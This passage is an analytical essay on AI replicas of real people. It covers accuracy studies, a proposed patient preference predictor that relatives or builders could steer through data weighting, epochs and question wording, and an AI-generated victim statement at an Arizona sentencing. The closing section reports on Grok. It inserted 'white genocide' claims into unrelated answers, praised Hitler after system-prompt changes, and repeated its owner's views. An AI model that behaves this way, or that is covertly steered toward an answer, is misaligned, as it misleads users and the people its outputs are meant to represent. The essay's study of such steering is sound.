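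Dividing a replica's accuracy by people's own consistency doesn't remove the problem. If people's answers to this question on two occasions correlate at 0.6, they give the same answer both times in 87% of cases. A replica that always answers yes would then score 92% after the division.

### Falling back on the average

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compares published replicas with a simple rule that predicts each person will give the other participants' average answer to a question. The rule scored higher than the replicas in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. On the data of Toubia and colleagues, it reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, and the replicas reached 89.0%. Replicas could still be useful for a new question, which has no human answers to average.

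Ahn and colleagues then subtracted the average answer to each question and measured how well the replicas predicted how far each person stood above or below it. Part of that difference is noise, since people change their answers over time. From the repeated answers, the researchers estimated that 61% of the variation was stable, while the replicas accounted for 5%.

Most of the stable part was specific to the question. People's general tendency to give higher or lower answers whatever the subject accounted for only 6 of the 61 points. The other 55 came from particular combinations of answers, such as enjoying jazz and disliking cilantro. The replicas recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

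In the studies by Peng and colleagues, the replicas explained 0.1% of the differences between individuals when given no personal information, 2.2% when given demographics, and still only 4.4% when given the full record. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better. A statistical regression explained 9.0% from the same records, although it could also learn from other people's answers to the question. The records therefore contain some information that the language models did not use.

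The results also depended heavily on the subject. The replicas recovered 13.4 points of the variation between people on ten questions about public policies, but only 0.4 points on 29 other questions. The records include party and political ideology, which strongly predict someone's view of a tax but are almost no help in predicting how they judge a gamble.

Relevance may also explain why other researchers report better results. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built replicas of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 survey questions the replicas hadn't seen. The highest correlation across people was 0.59. The survey covers work, family and household finances, so the prompt probably included answers closely related to many of the test questions. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*,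 found that when replicas took a personality test, giving them a selection of relevant answers worked nearly as well as giving them everything known about the person.

The best replicas in the revised work of Park and colleagues also reflect the individual to some extent, not just the average person. Replicas built from demographics matched a generic simulation, which had no information about the person, 75% of the time and their own person only 61%. Replicas given the interview and survey answers matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and their own person 73%. But even these replicas' attitudes followed ideology too closely. The average correlation between an attitude and the respondent's ideology was 0.26 among the real people and 0.38 among the replicas, so a replica of a conservative who holds a few liberal views is likely to leave out some of them.

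Replicas seem to be least accurate for people far from the average. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them complete a personality questionnaire as each person. In one set-up, GPT-4's average error for openness to experience was 0.50 on a five-point scale, lower than the 0.68 from drawing scores at random from a general population. But the error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of users and about 0.2 for the most open quarter. Most of these users scored high on openness, so a model that guessed high for everyone would have a low average error despite large errors for the few who scored low. All the models in this study are old, and they had fewer than 900 words per person on average.

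Replicas sometimes fall back on the model's own habits, which resemble neither the person being imitated nor the human average. Zhang and Ma gave replicas a classic experiment in which people see a number and then estimate how many countries there are in Africa. The number should pull people's estimates toward it, but one model's replicas gave the correct figure of 54 in 99.95% of cases, whoever they were imitating. In a hypothetical vaccine decision, about 45% of people refuse the vaccine, while the replicas' refusal rate ranged from 0.2% to 9.4% across five models.

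This matters for steering because an operator can benefit from an error without causing it. If the founder held an unusual view and the operator prefers the usual one, the replica may drift toward the usual one by itself. The operator only has to leave the error uncorrected, or choose a base model whose tendencies already suit them, and no edit would appear in any log.

### Judges who know the person

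Questionnaires leave out most of what relatives would recognise. *Identity from the Outside* calls Park and colleagues' result the strongest evidence that a replica can match a particular person, but notes that nobody who knew the participants judged the replicas in conversation.

Wellyanto and colleagues designed the Personal Imitation Game to test this. A judge chats for up to ten minutes with two players who both claim to be the same friend, then decides which one is the real friend. The players discuss an imaginary emergency, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid personal questions unrelated to the topic, because a question about last year's birthday present, for example, would immediately reveal the real friend.

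The researchers began with groups of three human friends. Judges identified the real friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which is hardly better than guessing. People who know someone well can often pass as that person for ten minutes, so the test is less demanding than it sounds.

They then tested their replica of one of the researchers, which used an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its prompt contained a personality profile, a description of his writing habits, a 2,400-word autobiography and about 25,000 tokens of messages retrieved from his archive. The judges were his friends, who didn't know a machine was involved.

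| Players | Result | Chance of a split at least this uneven if judges guess |
|---|---|---|
| Replica against a human friend imitating him | Judges chose the replica in 7 of 10 rounds | 34% |
| Replica against the researcher himself | Judges chose the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds | 26% |

Neither result is distinguishable from guessing. If judges could really pick out the researcher 65% of the time, an experiment would need about 85 rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting that ability. In the second test, the researcher also had to play two games at once, which may have made him act less like himself.

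The judges' explanations are more informative than the scores. Several noticed that the replica exaggerated the man's style, using too many emojis and the same greeting three times. One judge called the other player incompetent and got no reaction, whereas the real man would have argued. Another recognised the real man because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The replica received the same exchange but didn't follow up on it.

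In the rounds between humans, most groups relied on vocabulary, typing habits, sociability and diligence to tell their friends apart. They rarely used values or preferences, which people have little reason to reveal in a chat about an elephant. An operator could therefore reverse many of a replica's opinions without affecting how well it does in this game.

Other tests also use judges who know the person being imitated. In IMPersona, by Wellyanto and colleagues, people chat with one partner and say whether it is the human they know or a model trained on that person's messages. The best version, which combined fine-tuning with a system for storing memories, was taken for the human in 44.4% of conversations. Guo and colleagues' Individual Turing Test found that current methods fail to convince people who know the target but do far better with strangers. A politician's replica would therefore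 convince the public, who don't know the politician personally, more easily than it would convince the politician's family.

### When fine-tuning helps

In conversational tests, fine-tuning has done fairly well. IMPersona found that it beat prompting, although Guo and colleagues found retrieval better for opinions.

Results conflict on whether fine-tuning improves replicas' answers to questionnaires. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 27 billion weights on participants' responses and reached 75.2% on the General Social Survey, against 72.8% for the best replicas that used only a prompt. Fine-tuning did not improve results on personality, and in the economic games the model gave the same answer for nearly everyone. Ahn and colleagues found that two other models captured less of what was specific to each person after fine-tuning, even though the variety of answers across one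 model's replicas rose from 63% of the human level to 93%.

One likely reason is that the training covered the test questions in some cases but not in others. Ahn and colleagues also studied a model that its developers had fine-tuned on 170 social-science studies. It explained 7.6% of individual differences within those studies. In 40 studies outside its training data, it explained 0.7%, less than the 1.8% explained by a model without the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems to help when new questions resemble the training questions, but it can make predictions worse when they don't. An operator who tested only familiar questions would miss this.

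Training a replica to sound more like someone may not make it better at predicting whom that person will like. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, built replicas of 710 people from recorded video calls and let them talk in pairs. They then used the conversations to predict how much the real people had liked each other when they met. The basic replicas' conversations correlated with real liking at 0.28, compared with 0.09 for replicas adjusted to speak more like the people they imitated. That comparison was exploratory, and a planned one found no clear difference. The adjusted replicas also repeated whole sentences in most conversations, which may have caused the lower correlation.

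In *TwinVoice*, Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested models on social-media posts, private chats and characters from novels, and scored opinions, memory, reasoning, vocabulary, tone and sentence structure separately. Memory was among the models' weakest points. They did best on vocabulary and consistency of opinion, which suggests that replicas do not always capture manner before substance. In these tasks, however, the model usually had a record of what the person had already said. On a subset where models chose the person's real reply from four options, GPT-5 was right 60% of the time and a majority vote of human judges 66%.

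### What each test could catch

Sounding like someone, matching their past answers and predicting new ones are separate achievements, and each test would expose a different kind of steering.

| Test | What a good result supports | Steering it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Friends judge a conversation | The replica sounds like the person | Changed opinions on anything the conversation doesn't reach |
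| Replica answers questions the person has already answered | It matches the person's recorded views | Changed answers to any other question |
| Replica and living person both answer new questions | The method can predict some unrecorded views | Changes the operator makes after the test, or to another replica |

The Dennett quiz was unusual because it combined features of these designs. Dennett answered the same questions as the model, and experts judged the answers. Even so, a good result would have applied only to the prompt and settings the team used.

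Comparing a replica's answers with the person's recorded answers can reveal broad steering. If an honest replica matches 73% of someone's answers to 177 questions, chance alone would give its score a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, treating the questions as independent. Steering that lowered the score by 10 points would be noticeable if the family knew what an honest replica of that person should score, but they might not, because accuracy also varies from person to person.

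An operator with a single aim would not need to change that much. Reversing one of the 177 answers changes the score by at most 0.6 points, which is far too little to notice. The score might not change at all if the answer that matters is not among the 177, such as an answer about a sale that nobody proposed while the founder was alive.

The family could still test the method by having the same operator build replicas of several living business owners who have never discussed selling, then asking both the owners and their replicas about a sale. If nine out of ten replicas favoured selling but only half the owners did, the family would have good reason to distrust the founder's replica on this question. If the replicas' answers closely matched the owners', the family would know that the method can work for such people, but not whether the operator had used it the same way for the founder.

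## A proposal to predict what a patient would have wanted

Doctors regularly face a version of the founder's problem, because many patients who can no longer speak for themselves have left no instructions. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, a group of ethicists (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a replica to help. The paper opens with the case of S, a married woman of 26 who survives a cardiac arrest with severe brain damage. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. She made no advance directive, a document setting out a person's wishes for future treatment. Her husband and her parents strongly disagree about whether she would want to be kept alive.

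In many countries, doctors and relatives are supposed to use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would choose if she could. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) sets out the usual order of standards. Surrogates first follow any wishes the patient expressed in advance. If there are none, they work out her likely wishes from her values and past choices. They use her best interests only if they lack that evidence too. S's family is at the second step, where two honest people can reach different conclusions from the same evidence about her life.

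### How well relatives predict

Relatives often wrongly predict what treatment a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or when the two had discussed treatment beforehand. The finding about discussion may not hold everywhere. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review that found a median agreement of 71%, includes a 1994 study in which prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy.

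Earp and colleagues' description of surrogates as only slightly better than chance seems too harsh, since a coin toss would be right only half the time on a yes/no question. It is more informative to compare surrogates with a rule that ignores the individual. Shalowitz and colleagues tried a rule that predicts everyone will want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and that nobody will want it otherwise. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%.

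The rule would probably predict that S would refuse, because 75% of adults in one American survey said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. It would be wrong about the rest, who might include S. Earlier proposals for a patient preference predictor refined this approach with age, gender and other demographic facts, but critics objected that statistics about other people are not a patient's own reasons.

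### What the P4 would learn from

The Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, is meant to answer that objection. It would be a language model fine-tuned on texts by or about one patient, which doctors and relatives could question about her likely wishes. Earp and colleagues also want it to predict how strongly she would hold those wishes, and how much she would want her family involved. They list five versions, which builders could combine:

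| Version | Training data |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person's own e-mails, blog posts and social media posts, perhaps with records of past treatment decisions and transcripts of talks with doctors |
| 2 | The person's answers, while competent, to questions about hypothetical treatments |
| 3 | The person's choices in experiments that set one value against another |
| 4 | Answers from relatives and others close to the patient, alone or with the data above, most likely collected after she loses capacity |
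| 5 | Any of these data, but with a base model already trained on population surveys or health records |

Earp and colleagues point out that builders can give some sources more weight than others during fine-tuning, most simply by training on them for more epochs. For example, the model might make several passes over medical questionnaires and only one over a shopping history. Earp and colleagues present this as a way to improve accuracy and say that builders should test its effects. But extra epochs, like the extra copies in the earlier example, can also shift the answer toward whichever source a builder favours.

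Patients would ideally decide in advance which data to include and how much weight to give the prediction. Earp and colleagues take no firm position on what should happen if a patient never gave permission, but they list consent by a surrogate as one option.

### How the choices could decide S's case

Earp and colleagues do not say what S wrote, so the messages and numbers in this example are invented. Suppose she left 32 passages of equal length that bear on the decision. In e-mails to her parents, 18 passages favour continuing treatment in such a state and 2 oppose it. In messages to her husband, 3 favour continuing and 9 oppose it. If fine-tuning simply matches the proportions in the data, these are the results:

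| Training data | Continue to stop | Predicted chance that S would continue |
|---|---|---|
| All passages, equal epochs | 21 to 11 | 66% |
| E-mails to her parents only | 18 to 2 | 90% |
| Messages to her husband only | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Four epochs for the e-mails, one for the messages | 75 to 17 | 82% |
| One epoch for the e-mails, four for the messages | 30 to 38 | 44% |

Her husband could defend the last row by saying that she was franker with him. Her parents could say that she joked with her husband but thought carefully when she wrote to them. Both arguments are reasonable, and the choice between them can move the prediction across 50% without anyone forging or deleting messages. Training on both sets of messages for the same number of epochs is no more neutral, because it favours whichever relative received more messages.

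The wording of the question matters too. "Would S want a feeding tube to keep her body going?" and "Would S want doctors to stop giving her food and water?" describe the same decision but may push the prediction in opposite directions. If the first wording cut the predicted odds of continuing to a third and the second tripled them, the chance of continuing predicted by the model in the last row would be 21% with the first wording and 70% with the second.

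The family influences Version 4 more directly, because their answers become training data. If all three relatives filled in the same questionnaire and the software counted every answer equally, the parents' answers together would count twice as much as the husband's. But if the husband were her legal surrogate, he might be able to decide whether the builders could use her e-mails to her parents.

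In their later reply to critics, Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 could expose surrogates who are acting on their own emotional needs or financial interests, because those surrogates would have to explain why they disagreed with it. This could be a benefit if surrogates had no say in how the P4 was built. But if a surrogate had chosen the data, the P4 might agree with them for that reason, and a biased request would then seem to have independent support.

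### Four objections and the replies

The proposal drew fifteen responses in one journal. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) answers these and later criticisms, several of which directly concern steering.

Sharadin argues that features of a prompt that should not matter, such as politeness or word choice, often substantially affect a model's performance, so it is unclear which output is the model's actual prediction about the patient. Earp and colleagues accept that this is an important problem and add that framing also sways people. They propose testing prompts systematically and training the staff who write them, and they mention prompt ensembling, which combines the answers to several prompts.

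Ensembling should reduce the effect of accidental quirks of wording. It would help less if an interested party wrote all the prompts, since they might all be slanted the same way, and averaging the answers wouldn't remove that slant. In S's case, her husband could write half the prompts and her parents the other half, and the spread of the answers would be worth reporting along with the average.

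Starke and Jox worry that even after fine-tuning, a P4 could reproduce the views most common in the base model's training data, when the patient may have held the opposite view. Earp and colleagues call this a technical problem that builders can address, for instance by changing the number of epochs or how much of the model they update. They say that only experiments can show how closely a finished P4 would follow the base model's training data or the patient's own views. This is fair, but training for more epochs cannot teach the model an opinion that the patient never expressed.

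*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) provides some evidence on how much the base model could matter. Basu gave four models two medical cases and asked each model to make a recommendation and rate its aggressiveness from 1 to 5. With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2. Adding a sentence about the patient's values moved the ratings by only about 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, although every model always acknowledged those values. Asking GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values first did not make it more responsive to them.

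So a P4's builder might influence the answer by choosing the base model, and a reassuring sentence about the patient's values would not show that those values had much effect. But this was a small pilot with one run per condition. The models rated their own recommendations, and none was fine-tuned on a patient's texts.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports a similar weakness in language models prompted with 20 of a person's decisions about who should get a kidney. The examples barely improved the models' predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples predicted 82% of decisions correctly when people had to choose and 76% when they could remain undecided. The examples therefore contained useful information about the person that the language models mostly failed to use.

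Several critics object to using social media as a source because people post a curated version of themselves and may fear others' judgment. Earp and colleagues reply that a P4 could use interviews, questionnaires or health records instead. They also cite research suggesting that some people express their "true self" more easily online, and that posting habits might help to identify these people. People can also give polished answers in advance care planning, when they discuss future treatment with professionals. For example, they may overstate religious or family values and understate their wish for independence.

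This reply shows that social media isn't the only unreliable source, but not that the posts are a good guide to treatment. People in a planning conversation at least know what their answers are for, whereas S might have shared a post about a miraculous recovery just to comfort a friend. The builder would also have to make another choice if they used posting habits to decide whose posts are authentic.

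Validation may be the hardest problem. S cannot say whether a prediction is right, and if doctors withdraw treatment, she never will. Even if a patient recovers, the illness may have changed them. Earp and colleagues argue that predictions by relatives, or by any other method, face the same uncertainty, so researchers should compare the methods. Competent volunteers would answer hypothetical questions, while a P4 and the volunteers' relatives tried to predict their answers. Where possible, researchers would also study people shortly before they lose capacity, and again if they recover.

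This is a sensible way to compare average accuracy, but according to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

Earp and colleagues also suggest that a P4 with the 85% accuracy reported by Park and colleagues would be much better than most surrogates. But the 85% is not comparable to the 68% for surrogates, because it was measured relative to people's own consistency, while the 68% is a plain rate of agreement on different questions.

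### Unhelpful or unnecessary

Marchegiani (2026) makes a more basic criticism in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If a patient's texts contain clear evidence of what she wanted, her family and doctors can read it themselves and don't need a P4. If the texts contain no such evidence, the P4 has to rely on general patterns from its base model. It may still guess correctly, but the guess won't be based on her values, as personalisation was meant to ensure. The answer would look the same whether or not the texts contained the evidence, and relatives might trust it more if it sounded like her.

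Marchegiani gives the example of Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash. For most of her life, Alice told her family and the public that withdrawing life support is a sin. More recently, she confided doubts to a close friend but kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. Because the old view appears far more often, a P4 would probably predict that she wants to stay on life support. Training for extra epochs on recent or private messages would not solve this, because she expressed both views privately at around the same time. Marchegiani also asks why builders who already know which messages matter most would not simply read them.

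The alternative is a Patient Preference Retriever, which would search Alice's texts for relevant statements and quote them with their date, context and source. It would sort them into evidence for and against treatment and leave the decision to her family and doctors. For S, it could place her e-mails to her parents beside her messages to her husband, so that the family would understand the source of their disagreement, even if they might not resolve it.

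Many cases fall between Marchegiani's two. A patient may leave many weak clues, none decisive alone, and a statistical model may combine them better than a tired relative would. The kidney study suggests that this is possible, since a simple model fitted to 20 choices learned useful things. This supports some kind of prediction from personal data, but not necessarily with a fine-tuned language model.

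People could also steer a retriever, through the search query or the choice of archives. Sorting the evidence it finds takes judgment too. Marchegiani's sample output treats registering as an organ donor as evidence against life-sustaining treatment, and a remark about the importance of faith as evidence for it. Yet plenty of donors would want doctors to try everything first. A relative who saw the list could object to how it labels organ donation, but no one could find that label inside a fine-tuned model.

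Quoting messages exactly could violate privacy by revealing an affair or a friend's illness to the whole family. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results first. That reviewer would decide what the family sees, so it would matter who appointed them.

Funer and Hempeler would rather reduce the need for either tool. They argue that an advance directive is a deliberate choice, while even an accurate prediction is only evidence of a preference. They want more investment in digital tools that help people record their wishes in time. Some commentators on the P4 suggest having it draft an advance directive for the person to correct, which would have let S strike out a wrong prediction herself.

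### A prototype trained on survey answers

The first prototype came, surprisingly, from a group that included Starke and Jox. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke, Schopp and colleagues used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people to try to predict whether each person would want resuscitation after a cardiac arrest. One model used demographic facts, another used information that a hospital would probably have on record, and a third added richer information about personal preferences.

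All three models predicted people's answers better than the people's own partners did. The best average accuracy was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The researchers used fivefold cross-validation, training on four-fifths of the people, testing on the rest, and repeating this until they had tested on every fifth.

The prototype did not fine-tune a language model on anyone's writing, so it does not test the P4 as proposed. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) found that 65.2% of respondents in the Swiss part of the same survey wanted resuscitation. If the prototype's sample was similar, a program that always predicted yes would have scored about 65%, only five or six points below the best model. Earp and colleagues expect more personal data to raise accuracy further,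 possibly by a lot. They may be right, but the prototype's most personalised model scored no higher than 70.6%.

Only 9.3% of respondents correctly judged a 70-year-old's chance of surviving resuscitation outside a hospital, and those who overestimated it were more likely to want the procedure. A predictor trained on the respondents' answers would partly learn this mistake. It is unclear whether the predictor should predict what people said or what they would have said with better information.

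In a BMJ blog post, the developers of another resuscitation tool consider a similar choice between predicting the instruction in a patient's record, the one the patient would have wanted, and the one that patient and doctor would have agreed on. Earp and colleagues prefer to predict what fits a person's deeper values, even if fear or weakness of will would have led to a different choice. For example, they would not refuse a patient intravenous medicine just because she had a morbid fear of needles. This distinction makes sense for needles, but it could be risky in S's case, because someone who disliked one of her statements could call it a passing fear and her other statements her real values.

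A newer prototype at the National University of Singapore takes part in the discussion while people can still speak for themselves. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between the system and its users. But Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* reports that in about 12% of cases the system opposed a person's first choice and the person then accepted its reasoning. If the agreement figure counts final choices, some of it may reflect persuasion rather than prediction. Those people may have been right to reconsider, but an operator could use the same process to change a competent patient's recorded wishes, and she would sincerely confirm the new ones as her own.

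### Testing whether interested parties can shift the prediction

Earp and colleagues call for tests of accuracy, of how useful each kind of data is, and of what the public thinks. None of these tests includes a builder who wants a particular answer, and there is good reason to add one that does. To illustrate how instructions can inject different parties' values into a model, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, gave GPT-4 the case of a short 14-year-old boy whose need for growth hormone was debatable, and told it to take the position of his doctor, his insurer or his parents. A P4's builders would have subtler ways to influence its answers.

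A direct test could recruit 200 competent volunteers who share their texts and privately answer questions about treatment. One team would build a P4 for each volunteer under rules fixed in advance. A second team would try to steer each P4 towards continuing treatment, and a third would try to steer it towards stopping. The teams could choose sources, epochs, base models and question wording, but could not alter a text or instruct the model to give a particular answer.

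The neutral team should build every P4 twice, because training can vary by chance. Suppose its two versions disagree about 10 volunteers, while the versions from the two partisan teams disagree about 60. Most of the extra disagreement would then come from choices that the rules allow. The researchers could fix one of these choices at a time, such as the number of training epochs, to learn which rules would protect patients best. They could also check whether the partisan versions did worse on the volunteers' other answers. If they did no worse, an ordinary accuracy test would not detect this kind of steering.

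If the partisan teams could barely change the predictions, that would be good evidence against the worry, at least for that system and those questions. The predictions could still be wrong, since every version could share the same error from the base model.

Unlike accuracy, this kind of steerability can be measured without knowing what the patient wanted. A hospital could therefore run a small version of the test for S. Her husband and her parents would each propose a defensible set of texts, weights and questions, and an independent technician would build both versions. If both predicted the same choice, the family would at least know that the result did not depend on whose proposal the hospital used. If their predictions differed, the hospital could not use either to settle the dispute without first deciding whose proposal to accept.

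## Cases from courts, products and politics, and the law that applies

In May 2025, an AI likeness of a dead man spoke at his killer's sentencing in Arizona. The dead man's sister had written what it said, and the judge had no other version to compare it with, whereas the hospital in S's case could compare two versions of a prediction before relying on either.

### The Pelkey case

In November 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old Army veteran, in a road-rage confrontation at a red light in Chandler, Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter at a second trial in 2025. Before sentencing, Pelkey's family and friends could give victim impact statements describing him and how the crime had affected them.

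*After an Arizona man was shot* (Kim, 2025) reports that Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, gathered 48 statements from other people but struggled to write her own. She had not forgiven Horcasitas, but she felt sure that her brother would have, so she wrote a script as if he were speaking. Her husband and a business partner then made the video from the script, a funeral photograph and about four and a half minutes of footage, using several AI tools to generate the moving face and the voice.

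The video began with the avatar explaining that it was an AI recreation of Pelkey. It told Horcasitas that they could probably have been friends in another life, and added, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." Judge Todd Lang said he loved it. ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* reports that he also called it genuine. He said Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" fitted the character he had heard about that day. He sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter, reportedly a year more than prosecutors had sought.

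This is the extreme case of directed steering because Wales fixed the whole answer in advance, whereas editing a replica's prompt or corpus only makes some answers more likely. She told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she meant to sway the judge. But she also tried to be faithful to her brother. Although she had asked for the maximum sentence herself, she gave the avatar a gentler view that she believed was his.

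*AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) reports that Wales did not let the avatar ask for a particular sentence because she didn't know what her brother would have wanted. She also did not let it forgive Horcasitas outright, since she thought only her brother could decide that. The avatar said only that Pelkey believed in forgiveness. The judge still heard "obvious forgiveness", and so attributed to Pelkey an opinion that Wales had left out of the script.

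Lang seems to have understood that a relative wrote the speech. He told the family, "you allowed Chris to speak from his heart, as you saw it." But a listener who knows this may still respond to such a speech as the dead person's own.

### Did the video change the sentence?

Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, thinks the video made the sentence longer. He told Martinson that the judge had found three mitigating factors and that the prosecution had not given notice of any aggravating ones. Lamm argued that the judge had in effect used the video as an aggravating factor, which the judge was not allowed to do. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), a blog post that quotes the appeal ruling at length, reports that the prosecution asked for 9 years and the defence for 7, and that 10.5 years was the most the judge could impose without aggravating factors.

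Other explanations are possible. Ten people spoke for Pelkey and nearly 50 sent written statements, any of which might have moved Lang. Lang also let Horcasitas serve a second sentence, for endangerment, at the same time as the first. Prosecutors had wanted him to serve one after the other, so the total was shorter than they had asked for. Wales told Gault that Lang spoke for around half an hour and mentioned the video once, although the remarks in the appeal ruling refer to it several times.

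If the video did lengthen the sentence, it did so even though its message was one of forgiveness. It may have made Pelkey more vivid and likeable, which would make his death seem worse. Someone who checked the script for a call for harsh punishment would have found none.

### The appeal

Lamm did not object at the hearing, but he filed a notice of appeal within hours. The defence argued that the lifelike recreation made invented statements seem authoritative. The state and the family replied that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was no different from other videos shown at sentencing, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The state also argued that the siblings had been close and that the script was consistent with a statement Pelkey had written, which his brother read in court.

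On 30 September 2026, in *State v. Horcasitas*, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the manslaughter sentence. Because nobody had objected at the time, the judges could step in only for fundamental error. According to Brown's (2026) summary in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, they found the real footage of Pelkey in the video acceptable but the synthetic part unreliable, because it presented his sister's imagined statements as coming directly from him.

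The judges compared the video with photographs from an earlier murder case that showed a police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs had come close to being unfairly prejudicial, but they recorded a real moment, while the video showed thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister", as the panel put it in a passage quoted in CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. The judges could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but they had no doubt that it played a role.

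The ruling matters for replicas mainly because of how it treats disclosure. The avatar had said it was made with AI but had also called itself "a true representation" of Pelkey. "No disclaimer could cure that error," the panel wrote, according to Bot Mutiny. Viewers who see a label such as "made with AI" learn that the face is synthetic but not who chose the opinions, which mattered more here.

Maura Grossman, a professor at the University of Waterloo who studies AI in legal cases, told Kim in 2025 that she saw no major legal or ethical issues, partly because a judge, not a jury, had watched the video. Jennifer Sellitti, New Jersey's top public defender, disagreed. She told Martinson that a violent crime can change someone's lifelong views, so nobody could know whether Pelkey would still have believed in forgiveness. Sellitti suggested that Wales could have told the court about Pelkey's beliefs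 in her own name, or had the avatar read something he had written.

Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, would have wanted to see such a video before the hearing so that the defence could object. Arizona does not require victims to share their statements in advance, and Wales's lawyer learned of the video only the night before.

The same judge is due to sentence Horcasitas again, but the resentencing had no firm date when Gault reported in October 2026. Wales says she is prepared to read the avatar's script aloud herself. That would test the effect of the same words without the avatar's face and voice, but imperfectly, because the judge has already seen the video.

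### Changing Grok's instructions

The operator of a chatbot can change its answers to all users at once. The best-documented example is Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI and does not imitate a real person. xAI changed Grok's system prompt several times in 2025, and journalists measured some of the results.

On 14 May 2025, Grok spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked it about a player's statistics. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), xAI said an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could review every change.

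In July xAI itself made further changes. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters tested the changes. They asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, through xAI's programming interface, using the system prompts from different dates.

| Date of prompt, 2025 | Instruction or change | Example from the test |
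|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Prompt in use after the May incident | Would not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 |
| 6 July | Give "politically incorrect" answers | Said that the left was associated with more violent incidents |
| 11 July | Do not blindly trust mainstream media | Said there are only two genders; on 8 July it had said "potentially infinite" |

By 11 July the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). Bućan and colleagues saw the opposite in their experiments, where models given right-wing economic personas also expressed traditional social views. A few general instructions evidently gave xAI much less precise control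 than a full description of a political persona would have.

The reporters also tested a business version of Grok that runs without these instructions, and its answers were much more neutral. This is good evidence that much of the slant came from the prompt rather than the weights. The comparison with what users saw in July is less reliable, because xAI also replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July.

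Some changes came soon after Musk complained. WUSF (2025) reports that when Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the new answer was "low fertility rates". On 8 July, Grok went far beyond anything xAI said it wanted when it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to PolitiFact, this happened after the instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI apologised and blamed outdated code, active for 16 hours, that had made the bot susceptible to users' extremist posts.

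Grok 4 had a different problem, closer to imitation. When users asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject, so it could end up repeating Musk's views without being instructed to. xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, but could identify xAI as its maker. Willison (2025) found that xAI responded by adding an instruction to the prompt that answers "must stem from your independent analysis".

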